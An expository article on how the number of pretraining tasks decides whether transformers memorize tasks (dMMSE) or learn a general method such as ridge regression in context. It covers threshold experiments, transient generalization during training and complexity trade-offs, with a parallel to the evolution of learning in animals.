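# How many tasks make a transformer learn in context, compared with how variable environments select for learning

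## Storing tasks and learning new ones: the basic distinction

In-context learning is the ability of a trained neural network to learn a task from examples in its input without changing its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Whether a network can do this for tasks that were not in its training data depends heavily on how many different tasks the data contained. A network trained on few tasks stores them and treats every new problem as one of them, while a network trained on enough tasks learns a general method that also works on new ones. Evolutionary biologists have long studied the similar question of when natural selection produces animals that learn rather than animals that inherit their behaviour ready-made.

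### Predicting the next item

The networks in question are transformers, the architecture behind the GPT series of language models. A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words or, in simple experiments, plain numbers) and computes a prediction for the next one. Its characteristic component, self-attention, lets the computation at one position retrieve information from other positions, with learned similarity scores setting how much comes from where. Training adjusts the weights $\theta$ so that the tokens that really came next get high probability:

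$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[-\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \log p_{\theta}(z_{t+1} \mid z_1,\dots,z_t)\right]$$

where $z_1,\dots,z_T$ is a sequence from the training data. In-context learning involves no second training rule, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out. It is one use of the predictions that this rule produces. If a sequence opens with a run of solved problems and then poses another of the same kind, a good prediction of what comes next has to be the solution.

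The term "in-context learning" spread with GPT-3. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) put demonstrations of a task into the model's context window, the text it can process at once. They typically used 10 to 100 demonstrations and compared the results with those for a single demonstration or an instruction alone. Accuracy rose with the demonstrations even though the model's weights stayed fixed, and larger models gained more from them.

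GPT-3 is a poor place to study the effect of the number of training tasks, because nobody can say how many tasks a large collection of text contains, or where one task stops and the next begins. Researchers therefore build small artificial worlds in which the count is exact. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, chose linear regression. A task, here and in what follows, is one hidden rule that generates a whole training sequence. In their world the rule is a vector $w$ of $d$ numbers. A sequence consists of random inputs $x_1, x_2, \dots$ and their targets

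$$y_j = w \cdot x_j + \varepsilon_j,$$

where $\varepsilon_j$ is Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The experimenters draw $M$ such vectors once, from a standard Gaussian distribution, and every training sequence uses one of them. $M$ is the task diversity. The transformer predicts each $y$ from the current $x$ and the pairs before it, and the training loss is the squared error of those predictions.

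The inputs and noise are new in every sequence, so the network never gets the same sequence twice and has no individual examples to memorize. It can store the list of $M$ vectors, and from here on "memorizing" means storing that list.

### Two priors, two predictors

Suppose a statistician had to make the network's predictions. Under squared error the best guess for the next $y$ is its average over everything that could be true, weighted by how probable each possibility is after the context. For regression this means estimating the hidden vector by its posterior mean,

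$$\hat w = \frac{\int w\, p(w) \prod_j p(y_j \mid x_j, w)\, dw}{\int p(w) \prod_j p(y_j \mid x_j, w)\, dw},$$

and multiplying the estimate by the new input. The noise model fixes the terms $p(y_j \mid x_j, w)$. The only thing left to choose is the prior $p(w)$, the probability of each task before any examples arrive, and there are two natural choices.

A statistician who has the list of the $M$ training tasks gives each of them probability $1/M$ and everything else zero. The integrals turn into sums, and the result is the memorizing predictor. For regression Raventós and colleagues call it dMMSE, for discrete minimum mean squared error:

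$$\hat w_{\text{dMMSE}} = \pi_1 w^{(1)} + \dots + \pi_M w^{(M)}, \qquad \pi_i = \frac{e^{-R_i/2\sigma^2}}{e^{-R_1/2\sigma^2} + \dots + e^{-R_M/2\sigma^2}}$$

Here $R_i$ is the sum of stored task $i$'s squared errors, $(y_j - w^{(i)} \cdot x_j)^2$, over the examples in the context. The estimate is an average of the stored vectors, weighted by how well each fits the context. Because the weights fall exponentially as $R_i$ grows, a stored task that fits somewhat worse than the best one soon gets almost no weight.

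A statistician who has no list, and knows only that tasks come from a standard Gaussian, uses that Gaussian as the prior and arrives at the generalizing predictor. The posterior is then Gaussian too, and its mean is the vector that minimizes

$$\sum_j (y_j - w \cdot x_j)^2 + \sigma^2 \lVert w \rVert^2 .$$

That is ridge regression: least squares with a penalty on large coefficients. Its solution is

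$$\hat w_{\text{ridge}} = (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} X^\top y,$$

with the inputs as the rows of $X$ and the targets in $y$. The size of the penalty follows from the noise. The noisier the data, the more the estimate shrinks towards zero, the centre of the prior.

The same pair of predictors exists wherever tasks come from a known distribution. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, define the memorizing predictor as a Bayesian average over the training tasks, and the generalizing predictor as a Bayesian average over the distribution those tasks were drawn from. In one of their settings, each task is an urn with its own mixture of coloured balls. The memorizing predictor works out which training urn the draws probably came from and predicts from that urn's proportions. The generalizing predictor counts the colours drawn so far, with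 a small allowance for colours that have not yet appeared. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) uses the corresponding pair for Markov chains, in which each symbol depends on the one before. The memorizing predictor identifies the chain, and the generalizing predictor counts the transitions between symbols.

Researchers use "in-context learning" and "Bayesian" in different ways. Both predictors adapt to the context with fixed weights, so both count as in-context learning under the definition above, although some authors reserve the phrase for the generalizing one. Both are also Bayesian, but Raventós and colleagues put "non-Bayesian" in their title because a network that behaves like ridge regression departs from the Bayes-optimal answer for the tasks it trained on. Wurgaft and colleagues reply that the same behaviour is Bayes-optimal for the wider distribution,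 and can also count as optimal given the training data if simpler predictors start with higher prior probability. The two groups define the predictors the same way but disagree about which prior to use when deciding whether a network is Bayesian.

A similar but less clean split appears in ordinary language models. *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (2023) separates task recognition from task learning. A model can recognize a prompt full of film reviews labeled "positive" and "negative" as sentiment classification from the look of the inputs and labels alone, then use what it stored in training. If the labels are replaced with arbitrary symbols, assigned at random for each prompt, the model can learn the mapping only from the pairs. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) traces the two abilities to different attention heads, the parallel units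 that make up self-attention. Removing the recognition heads makes recognition collapse, while removing the learning heads mainly lowers accuracy. This split only partly matches the one between the two predictors, because task recognition here ignores how inputs and labels are paired, whereas dMMSE uses the pairs to choose among its stored tasks.

### A worked example

A case with one dimension and two training tasks shows how differently the predictors behave. The training tasks are $w = +1$ and $w = -1$, the noise variance is 0.25, and the true task is a new one, $w = 0.5$. The context holds a single example, $x = 1$ and $y = 0.5$, which happens to contain no noise.

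For dMMSE, the stored task $+1$ misses the target by 0.5 and the stored task $-1$ misses it by 1.5. With $1/(2\sigma^2) = 2$, their unnormalized weights are

$$e^{-2 \times 0.25} = e^{-0.5} \approx 0.607 \qquad \text{and} \qquad e^{-2 \times 2.25} = e^{-4.5} \approx 0.011 .$$

The weight on $+1$ is about 55 times the weight on $-1$. After normalization, the weights are 0.982 and 0.018, so the estimate is $0.982 - 0.018 \approx 0.96$. Ridge regression gives $0.5 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.40$.

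Each repeat of the same example multiplies the ratio of the two dMMSE weights by another factor of 55 and reduces the influence of the ridge penalty.

| Identical examples in the context | dMMSE estimate | Ridge estimate | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

Ridge's estimate approaches the true value. The memorizing predictor's estimate starts 0.5 too low and ends 0.5 too high, and going from one example to ten only removes the remaining doubt about a wrong answer. The arithmetic is correct, because under a prior that allows only $+1$ and $-1$, data at 0.5 are overwhelming evidence for $+1$. The prior assigns zero probability to the possibility that neither stored task is the right one.

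On the training tasks the order reverses, and dMMSE is more accurate than ridge. If the true task is $w = +1$ and the single example is $x = 1$, $y = 1$, dMMSE estimates 0.999 and ridge only 0.80, because ridge still shrinks its estimate towards zero. About one time in 44, noise pushes $y$ below zero and the dMMSE estimate falls closer to the wrong stored task, which produces a large error. Even with these cases included, the mean squared error after one example is about 0.07 for dMMSE, against 0.20 for ridge.

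### Why training should favour the memorizing predictor

That advantage holds for any $M$ by definition. For every possible context, the posterior mean under the training tasks has the lowest expected squared error of any function of the context when the tasks come from the training set, and training minimizes this error. Raventós and colleagues note that the loss of dMMSE on the training tasks is a lower bound for the transformer's, and that a network that fully minimized its training loss would behave like dMMSE. Ridge has the lowest possible new-task loss, the prediction error on tasks drawn afresh from the Gaussian, but training does not use that loss.

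A large $M$ narrows the difference between the two predictors. If the worked example had a third training task at $w = 0.4$, dMMSE would estimate about 0.40 after ten examples instead of 1.00. As examples accumulate, the memorizing predictor's estimate approaches the stored task that fits the context best, so its error on a new task depends on how far away the nearest stored task is. A few dozen tasks leave only small gaps between them in one dimension, but the space of possible vectors in eight or more dimensions is so much larger that even many thousands leave wide gaps, and the two predictors still give clearly different estimates.

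Yet in this range, where $M$ is large but the predictors still disagree, Raventós and colleagues trained transformers that predicted like ridge regression on new tasks and had a higher training loss than dMMSE would have. Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, call such generalization "rather paradoxical". They see the same paradox in diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. A diffusion model that fully optimized its training objective could only reproduce its training images, so it must fall short of the optimum to generate anything new.

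Limited capacity might explain why a network fails to memorize so many tasks, but not why it instead learns the predictor that matches the distribution the tasks came from. Wurgaft and colleagues ask why this happens, and why, at some intermediate values of $M$, a network first behaves like the generalizing predictor and later in training switches to the memorizing one. They propose that the network trades off fit against complexity. A list of $M$ tasks takes more to encode than a general rule, so the network favours the rule unless the training data outweigh that preference. Turnbull and Simon propose instead that the generalizing predictor is roughly a simplified version of the memorizing one, and that a network passes through it on the way. Both accounts attribute the general method to how networks learn, because the training objective by itself favours the list.

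### The question in biology

The corresponding question in biology is which environments lead selection to favour learning over a fixed response, meaning inherited behaviour that does not depend on the individual's experience. Learning here means a change in behaviour that results from experience. It is one form of plasticity, the capacity of a single genotype to produce different traits in different conditions. Kozielska and Weissing (2024), in *A neural network model for the evolution of learning in changing environments*, summarize the usual expectation. If the environment hardly changes, genes can encode the right behaviour, and exploring only takes time away from feeding. If it changes too fast, what an animal learns is out of date before the animal can use it. Selection should therefore favour learning at moderate rates of change. Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo (2019), in *Components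 of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment*, describe a consensus that the predictability of change is crucial as well as its timescale. *On the Evolution of Learning* recounts Stephens's more specific argument from 1991 that learning is advantageous where conditions differ between generations but stay regular within one, so that an individual's own early experience is a better guide than its parents' behaviour. The regression experiments have a similar structure, since the hidden vector changes from one sequence to the next but stays fixed within each. They differ in that the same $M$ vectors keep coming back, so storing them remains an option throughout training.

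## Linear regression: the experiment that found a threshold

The first regression experiments drew a new task for every training sequence, so the network had no fixed list of tasks to store. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022), each task was a vector of 20 numbers. Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues also drew a new task for each sequence in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (2022), and found that trained transformers closely matched ridge regression with the penalty suited to the noise. Good training should produce this result when tasks are unlimited, because training tasks and new tasks then come from the same distribution and the same predictor is best for both.

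The idea of a task-diversity threshold dates from a 2023 study by Raventós and colleagues, who made the number of training tasks, $M$, finite and varied it up to $2^{20}$, about a million. Kirsch and colleagues had already reported in 2022 that in-context learning appears in a toy classification problem as the number of training tasks grows. Regression has the advantage that the best predictor for the training tasks and the best predictor for new tasks are both known exactly. So if a network does well on new tasks, one can check whether the training tasks have become a good sample of the whole distribution or the network has departed from the best predictor for its training data.

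### The set-up

Each task vector has 8 dimensions, each sequence contains 16 pairs of inputs and targets, and the noise variance is 0.25. The main network, which Raventós and colleagues call the base model, is a tiny transformer with the GPT-2 architecture. It has 8 layers, internal vectors of width 128 and 2 attention heads per layer. It trains for 500,000 steps on 256 sequences per step, or 128 million sequences in total. Each task therefore appears in about 2 million sequences when there are 64 tasks, and in about 7,800 when there are 16,384.

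Half of the 16 predictions in each sequence are based on fewer than 8 examples, too few to determine a vector of 8 numbers. For these predictions, the prior makes a large difference, and a predictor with access to the list of tasks has a clear advantage.

Raventós and colleagues compared each trained network with dMMSE and with ridge in two ways. They measured its error, both on fresh sequences from the training tasks and on new tasks. They also gave the network and a reference predictor the same contexts and averaged the squared difference between their predictions:

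$$\Delta = \frac{1}{d}\,\mathbb{E}\left[(\hat y_{\text{network}} - \hat y_{\text{reference}})^2\right]$$

Here $d$ is the dimension, the reference is dMMSE or ridge, and the average is over contexts and all positions in the sequence. A $\Delta$ of zero means the transformer and the reference agree everywhere. This measure is stricter than a comparison of errors, because two predictors can have the same average error while making different mistakes.

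### A gradual drift towards ridge

Up to about $2^6$ tasks, the network's error follows that of dMMSE, close to the minimum on the training tasks and much higher than ridge's on new ones. Above $2^6$, the network's error moves away from dMMSE's and towards ridge's on both kinds of task. The error of dMMSE also approaches that of ridge as the number of tasks $M$ grows, but the network's error gets close with far fewer tasks. Over a wide range of $M$, the network has clearly lower error than dMMSE on new tasks but higher error on the training tasks.

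It would be natural to read $2^6$ as the threshold. The drift, however, only describes networks that have had one particular amount of training.

### The crossing test

The experiment finds the threshold by training a network on more data from the same $M$ tasks and checking whether its predictions move towards or away from dMMSE. One would expect them to move towards dMMSE whatever $M$ is, because the extra sequences contain no new tasks, only more information about the old ones.

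1. Draw $M$ task vectors and keep them fixed.
2. Train one network with 256 sequences per step and another with 512, both for 500,000 steps. The larger batches give the network twice as many sequences from every task.
3. Measure how far each network's predictions are from ridge on new tasks.
4. Repeat this for many values of $M$ and plot the distance against $M$, with one curve for each batch size.

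The extra data have moved the network away from ridge where the curve for 512 lies above the curve for 256, and closer to ridge where it lies below. The task-diversity threshold is the value of $M$ at which the curves cross.

The first two curves cross between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$ tasks (16,384 and 32,768), and a third curve, for batches of 1,024, crosses them in the same place. Between $2^{10}$ and $2^{14}$ tasks, more data made the networks behave less like ridge regression. Above the crossing, more data made them behave more like ridge regression on both new tasks and training tasks, even though dMMSE would have given a lower training loss.

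A network trained on $2^{12}$ tasks, well past $2^6$, beats dMMSE on new tasks, but this success depends on stopping training early. With twice the data, the network becomes less like ridge, whereas a network trained on $2^{15}$ tasks improves on new tasks. Testing the $2^{12}$-task network only once would therefore give the misleading impression that it had learned a general method.

If these movements continued, the gradual drift would become steeper with every increase in data. With unlimited data per task, all networks below the threshold would end up at dMMSE and all networks above it at ridge, which is why Raventós and colleagues call this a phase transition. The limit is an extrapolation, based on a fourfold range of data for the base model.

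Batch size itself has little effect on the result. Doubling the number of steps at a batch size of 256 put the crossing in the same place. Raventós and colleagues also split the same total amount of data in three ways: batches of 128 for a million steps, 256 for 500,000 and 512 for 250,000. At every $M$, the network's distance from each of the two reference predictors was the same for all three splits.

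### Are the networks undertrained?

Perhaps every network approaches ridge early in training and turns towards dMMSE later, and the networks above the threshold have not trained long enough to turn. To test this, Raventós and colleagues used a model with 4 layers and a width of 64, small enough to train for much longer. Its crossing lies between $2^{11}$ and $2^{12}$ tasks. The crossing did not move when they trained the model for 2 million steps with batches of 512, eight times the data of the shortest run.

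Small models trained on few tasks do turn back. Their distance from ridge falls to a minimum and then rises as they approach dMMSE, a course that the next section follows in detail. Raventós and colleagues call the step at which the distance is smallest $t^*$, since anyone who wanted ridge should stop training there. For $M$ up to $2^{10}$ they found

$$t^* \propto M^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha \approx 0.47,$$

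so that four times as many tasks delay the turn by a factor of about 1.9. If undertraining were the whole explanation, the turn should keep coming later at this modest rate. Above $2^{10}$ tasks the law breaks instead. The distance from ridge kept falling until the end of the 2 million steps, well after the point at which the law would put the turn, and above the threshold the learning curves resembled that of a network trained on unlimited tasks. The break comes at slightly fewer tasks than the crossing, so the two measurements agree only roughly.

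This is good but not conclusive evidence against simple undertraining. Raventós and colleagues note that their runs are finite and that the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight change, shrinks during training. Because it reaches zero at the last step, a network can barely change its weights late in a run and is unlikely to turn back then. Wurgaft and colleagues dispute the claim. In their 8-dimensional regression runs of 100,000 steps, networks that kept generalizing throughout came closer to both ridge and dMMSE. With 256 or 512 tasks they seemed to approach dMMSE faster, and Wurgaft and colleagues expect all of them to switch eventually. Models simple enough to solve exactly, covered in a later section, make it easier to decide whether a threshold would survive unlimited training.

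### A blurred list?

A network with too little capacity to store 16,000 vectors exactly might store them approximately. A rough list would cover some of the gaps between tasks and could pass for a general method. Raventós and colleagues modelled this by replacing each stored vector with a small Gaussian cloud around it:

$$p(w) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathcal{N}\left(w;\, w^{(i)},\, \varepsilon^2 I\right)$$

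They call the best predictor under this prior smoothed dMMSE. If $\varepsilon$ is zero, it is ordinary dMMSE, and if $\varepsilon$ is very large, the prior is much too wide. They chose the $\varepsilon$ that gave the lowest error on new tasks, which favors the smoothed predictor because the network never trains on new tasks. The transformer still beat the smoothed predictor with $2^{13}$ or more tasks.

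The comparison rules out this kind of blur and shows that imprecise storage alone does not explain the network's behaviour. Adding clouds to vectors drawn from a Gaussian always makes the prior wider than that Gaussian, so no value of $\varepsilon$ turns smoothed dMMSE into ridge. A blur that also pulled the stored vectors towards zero would do better, and with enough pull it would become ridge.

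Raventós and colleagues also tested the network on tasks between the training tasks. They interpolated between pairs of training vectors, rescaling each intermediate vector to the pair's average length so that the midpoints were not unusually short. With $2^5$ training tasks, the network did as badly as dMMSE in the middle. With $2^{10}$, it did better than dMMSE there but worse than ridge. With $2^{15}$, it matched ridge along the whole path, while dMMSE still failed at the midpoint.

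The trained weights give another kind of evidence. Suppose one takes a network trained on $M$ tasks and another trained on unlimited tasks, and averages their weights number by number. If the two have settled on similar solutions, the averaged network should work about as well as they do. If they have settled on different ones, it will usually work badly. The loss barrier measures this:

$$L\left(\frac{\theta_1+\theta_2}{2}\right) - \frac{L(\theta_1)+L(\theta_2)}{2}$$

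where $L$ is the loss on the $M$ training tasks. For each $M$, Raventós and colleagues trained four small models with the same starting weights, inputs and noise, so that only the tasks differed. The barriers to the unlimited-task networks were large below $2^{13}$ tasks and small from about $2^{13}$ upward. Networks trained on many tasks also had weights closer to those of the unlimited-task networks. The change comes at about three times the number of tasks at which the small model's curves cross, so it supports a change of solution somewhere in this region more than it confirms the exact threshold.

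The effect also appears with non-Gaussian tasks. Raventós and colleagues repeated the crossing test with task vectors whose entries came from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian. Ridge is not the best predictor for new tasks of this kind, so they approximated the best one with a transformer trained on unlimited Laplace tasks. The threshold again lay between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$ tasks, and above it more data lowered the error on new tasks.

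### What moves the threshold

The number of tasks needed depends on the problem and on the network.

| Network | Task dimension | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Small (4 layers, width 64) | 8 | between $2^{11}$ and $2^{12}$ |
| Base (8 layers, width 128) | 8 | between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$ |
| Large (12 layers, width 256) | 8 | about $2^{14}$ |
| Large | 16 | about $2^{15}$ |
| Large | 32 | about $2^{16}$ |

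To compare dimensions, Raventós and colleagues gave each sequence twice as many pairs as the vector has dimensions and raised the noise to keep the signal-to-noise ratio constant. Doubling the dimension roughly doubled the threshold. There are only three points, from a grid that rises in powers of two, so the relationship can only be described as roughly linear.

Even so, this growth is much slower than a list would need. Keeping the nearest stored vector equally close when the dimension doubles means roughly squaring the list's length, from $2^{14}$ vectors in 8 dimensions to about $2^{28}$ in 16. At $2^{20}$ tasks, the network's predictions stayed close to ridge in every dimension tested, while dMMSE's moved further from ridge as the dimension grew. The network's success on new tasks therefore cannot come from having training tasks near every possible task.

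Raventós and colleagues increased weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero during training, over three orders of magnitude, and the threshold fell consistently. However, networks above the threshold then matched ridge less well. The researchers take the lower threshold to suggest that ordinary training, without explicit weight decay, has some implicit bias that works in the same direction, though they do not identify it.

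More capacity raises the threshold, at least in small networks. Wider or deeper versions of the small model needed more tasks before extra data pushed them towards ridge. One reading is that the threshold marks the longest list of tasks a network can hold. By the usual count for GPT-2 (12 times the square of the width per layer), the small model has about 0.2 million weights in its layers and the base model about 1.6 million. The base model therefore has about eight times as many weights, and its threshold is also about eight times as high.

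This pattern does not extend to larger models. The large model has about six times as many weights as the base model but nearly the same threshold in 8 dimensions, though it trained with a lower learning rate. Widening the base model did not change its threshold either. Raventós and colleagues suggest that capacity limits the small model but not the base model. If so, capacity explains the threshold in very small networks, and something else must set it in larger ones.

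### What "non-Bayesian" means here

The title of the 2023 paper challenges a theory proposed by Xie and colleagues in 2021, that in-context learning is Bayesian inference over the tasks in the training data. According to this theory, the network infers which of those tasks the prompt comes from and continues accordingly. The theory is hard to test for language, but for regression it gives an exact formula, dMMSE. Networks trained on few tasks follow that formula, but those trained on more tasks than the threshold do not. dMMSE and ridge still make clearly different predictions at $2^{15}$ tasks, so a network that matches ridge there cannot also match dMMSE.

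"Non-Bayesian" therefore means "not Bayesian with the training tasks as the prior". *The Effects of Pretraining Task Diversity on In-Context Learning of Ridge Regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023), an earlier workshop version of the study, described the same finding by saying that the high-diversity networks behave like the Bayesian estimator for the underlying distribution.

### What matching ridge shows about the computation inside

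Saying that a network behaves like ridge regression describes its outputs. One can compute the ridge solution by inverting a matrix, by updating the solution one example at a time, or by starting from zero and repeatedly taking small steps that reduce the error. These procedures all give the same answer when run to completion, so comparing outputs cannot show which one a network uses, or whether it uses any of them.

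In 2022 the leading candidate was gradient descent, the method of small steps. The idea has a simple mathematical basis. Take $N$ examples, start from $w = 0$ and take one step of size $\eta$ down the gradient of the squared error. The result is $w_1 = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_j y_j x_j$, and the prediction for a new input $x$ is

$$\hat y = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} y_j\,(x_j \cdot x).$$

Each example contributes its target, weighted by how similar its input is to the new input. Self-attention computes the same kind of sum, but normally passes the similarity scores through a softmax function, which turns them into positive numbers that add up to one. Without the softmax, a single attention layer can carry out this step exactly.

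von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, worked out the weights that such a linear attention layer would need. They then trained one on noiseless regression problems, mostly with 10 dimensions and 10 examples. Apart from rescalings that leave the output unchanged, training arrived at the weights they had worked out. Networks with several layers did better than plain gradient descent, because they also learned to correct for the shape of the error surface. This is unusually direct evidence, since it compares weights as well as outputs. It concerns attention without softmax, though, and von Oswald and colleagues expected it to explain only "a limited part of a complex process".

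Akyürek and colleagues studied full transformers and proved that one can perform a gradient step, or update a ridge solution with one new example, in a fixed number of layers. The method that best described their trained networks depended on depth. Networks with one layer were closest to a single gradient step, though not very close. Those with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more matched ordinary least squares. These comparisons used data without noise, for which least squares is the right answer.

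They also trained probes, small auxiliary networks that read a chosen quantity from the internal state of a frozen transformer. In a 16-layer network, $X^\top y$ became readable around layer 7 and the least-squares solution around layer 12, the order one would expect from a regression algorithm. But the gradient step and the ridge formula both use $X^\top y$, which is the sum $\sum_j y_j x_j$, so finding it does not favour either method. The probes also had to be nonlinear to read the quantities well, whereas the theoretical constructions store them in plain form. And a probe can find information that the later layers never use.

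A regression algorithm should work on inputs and targets of any size and in any direction, but a network that has only fitted its training distribution may not. In *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models*, Liu, Grogan and colleagues (2025) trained standard transformers on noiseless problems with 5 unknowns and 20 equations, which gradient descent can solve to the limit of computer arithmetic. The transformers' squared error stopped improving at about $10^{-8}$, roughly a million times the error gradient descent can reach, and going from 32 to 64 layers hardly helped. When the researchers made the targets ten times as large as in training, the squared error of a 12-layer network rose by a factor of $10^8$. It would rise by a factor of 100 for any method whose predictions scale with the targets.

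An error of $10^{-8}$ would be too small to notice in the threshold experiment, where the noise variance is 0.25. The failure with larger targets matters more, because it shows how closely a network's method can depend on the range of its training data. Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025), in *Transformers Don’t In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, found the same dependence on the direction of the inputs. They trained GPT-2-style networks on 20-dimensional problems in which the inputs always lay in one 10-dimensional subspace, then tested them with inputs from the whole space. Unlike least squares, the transformers could not handle this change.

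Hill and colleagues report very similar failures when they restricted the task vectors instead of the inputs, but those failures are weaker evidence. If every training task lies in a subspace, the best predictor for that distribution assigns no probability to tasks outside it, so it fails on them too. A network can therefore fail that test and still be an excellent generalizing predictor in the sense used here. Restricting the inputs is more revealing because the tasks still come from the full Gaussian, and ridge with the usual prior would handle the unfamiliar inputs easily. The network had learned a function that is right on familiar inputs, and nothing in its training determined what it should do on other inputs.

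The question remains open for standard transformers. It is easier to answer for networks with linear attention, where researchers can multiply out the trained weights and read off the update rule. Lutz, Gangrade and colleagues did this in *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms* (2025) for a network trained to fill in missing blocks of matrices. They found a single iterative rule that converges much faster than plain gradient descent. *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?* (2026) argues that deep transformers infer the task gradually from layer to layer, and that depth and feed-forward blocks allow a much wider range of methods than gradient descent.

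*In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) describes a small transformer that computes the least-squares line directly, and says the experimental evidence that training produces gradient descent is "still unclear". According to *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026), gradient descent needs four steps to match that direct solution, and a network of this size appears too simple to carry them out.

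Raventós and colleagues did not examine the mechanism, and identifying the threshold does not require knowing it. The crossing test uses only the distance between the network's predictions and those of ridge regression, on inputs drawn as they were in training, so it shows which function the network approaches, however the layers compute it. The circuits themselves have been easier to find for Markov chains, where the memorizing and generalizing predictors require visibly different operations.

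## Regression over the course of training: ridge first, stored tasks later

A network trained on a moderate number of regression tasks can learn ridge regression and then lose it. Early in training, its loss on new tasks falls close to that of ridge, then climbs to the much higher level of dMMSE. Its loss on the training tasks falls throughout. Researchers call this temporary appearance of the general method "transience."

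Singh and colleagues made the term popular with *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023). They trained transformers to classify images using labelled examples in the context. The networks at first took labels from the context, but gradually shifted to labels memorized in training and could no longer handle new pairings of images and labels. *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism*, by Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal, reports the same rise and fall of in-context learning in linear regression. Wurgaft and colleagues trace the effect to a 2022 classification study by Chan and colleagues.

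### Twenty-four runs from the same starting weights

In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) followed the whole course of training for a transformer with 2 layers and 2.65 million weights. The tasks had 8 dimensions, and each sequence contained 16 pairs. They trained the transformer once for each of 23 values of $M$ from 1 to $2^{15}$, and once with unlimited tasks. All 24 runs started from the same weights and lasted 150,000 steps of 1,024 sequences.

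Each larger task set contained all the smaller ones, so every network trained on the first task. All 24 networks can therefore be compared on the same sequences from that task.

| Training tasks ($M$) | Step with the lowest new-task loss | Behaviour at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2,570 | dMMSE |
| 32 | 3,180 | dMMSE |
| 64 | 9,200 | dMMSE |
| 128 | 14,700 | dMMSE |
| 256 | 29,700 | between the two |
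| 512 | 34,400 | ridge |
| 1,024 | 145,300 | ridge |

Transience is clear with 16 to 128 tasks. With 182 or 256 tasks, the loss on new tasks rises only part of the way back, and with 362 or more, the networks approach ridge and stay there. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) reports a similar contrast in a simplified model with 10-dimensional tasks. The model's loss on new tasks rises during training on 10 tasks and falls steadily during training on 100, while its training loss falls in both cases.

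The boundary at a few hundred tasks is far below the $2^{14}$ of the crossing test, but Carroll and colleagues record where each network ends up after a fixed amount of training, while the crossing test records which way extra data moves it. Their network also has fewer, wider layers, and their data have half the noise variance. Their learning rate rose for 50,000 steps and then stayed constant, whereas in the earlier experiment it shrank to zero. Even without that decay, the networks trained on many tasks did not move from ridge toward the stored tasks.

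To track how the function itself changes, and not just its loss, Carroll and colleagues gave every saved version of every network the same 512 sequences from the first task. Each version's $512 \times 16 = 8{,}192$ predictions are the coordinates of a point, so a training run traces a path through a space of 8,192 dimensions. They then applied principal component analysis to all the paths together to find the directions in which the points vary most. The first direction mostly tracks training progress. The second correlates with the difference between dMMSE and ridge, even though the analysis included neither predictor.

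On a map of these two directions, networks trained on few tasks go straight to dMMSE. As $M$ grows, the paths bend further towards ridge before turning to dMMSE, and above the boundary they end at ridge.

The map calls for some caution because its two directions cover only 27.5% of the variation, and this kind of analysis produces curves with turning points even from random walks. Carroll and colleagues trust the turning points because they coincide with the minima in new-task loss, which is independent evidence.

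### Accuracy against complexity

Panwar and colleagues suggested that networks learn ridge first because it is simpler, but a constant bias toward simplicity would not explain why they later switch to dMMSE. Wurgaft and colleagues, like Carroll and colleagues, propose a trade-off between fit and complexity, which can explain both steps because its balance shifts during training. The complexity of the task list grows with $M$ and that of ridge does not, but neither changes over time. Each additional sequence adds to the accuracy advantage of dMMSE, which eventually outweighs its greater complexity.

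This would explain all three courses. With a short list of tasks, dMMSE is no more complex than ridge and much more accurate, so the network learns it directly. With a medium list, dMMSE is more complex, so the network learns ridge first. With a long list, dMMSE is far more complex than ridge and only slightly more accurate, so the switch would come after any ordinary training run has ended.

Carroll and colleagues take their version from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics for models in which many different weight settings give the same function. After $n$ training examples, the theory scores the region of weights around a solution by

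$$F \approx n\,\ell + \lambda \log n,$$

where $\ell$ is the average loss, $\lambda$ is the solution's local learning coefficient (LLC), and the solution with the lower score has the higher posterior probability. The LLC is roughly the number of parameters that the solution really uses. If many weights can change without affecting the loss, it is low. If most of them have to keep nearly their present values, it is high.

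In an invented example, dMMSE has a loss 0.01 lower than ridge and an LLC 20 higher. After 1,000 examples, the lower loss contributes 10 in favor of dMMSE and the higher LLC contributes $20 \ln 1000 \approx 138$ against it, so ridge is favored. After 100,000 examples, the two terms are 1,000 and 230, so dMMSE is favored. The switch comes at about 20,000 examples. If a larger $M$ halves the loss gap, the switch comes at about 43,000 examples, even if the LLC gap stays the same.

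To estimate the LLC of a trained network, Carroll and colleagues moved its weights randomly near their final values, with a bias towards low loss, and measured how much the loss rose on average. They plot the results without tabulating them. The absolute size of the LLC means little because it depends on the architecture, so the order of the networks is what matters. Networks trained on many tasks all have about the same LLC as the network trained on unlimited tasks, which they take as the value for ridge. Among the networks that end at dMMSE, the LLC starts below this value, rises with $M$, and passes it at about the number of tasks where transience begins.

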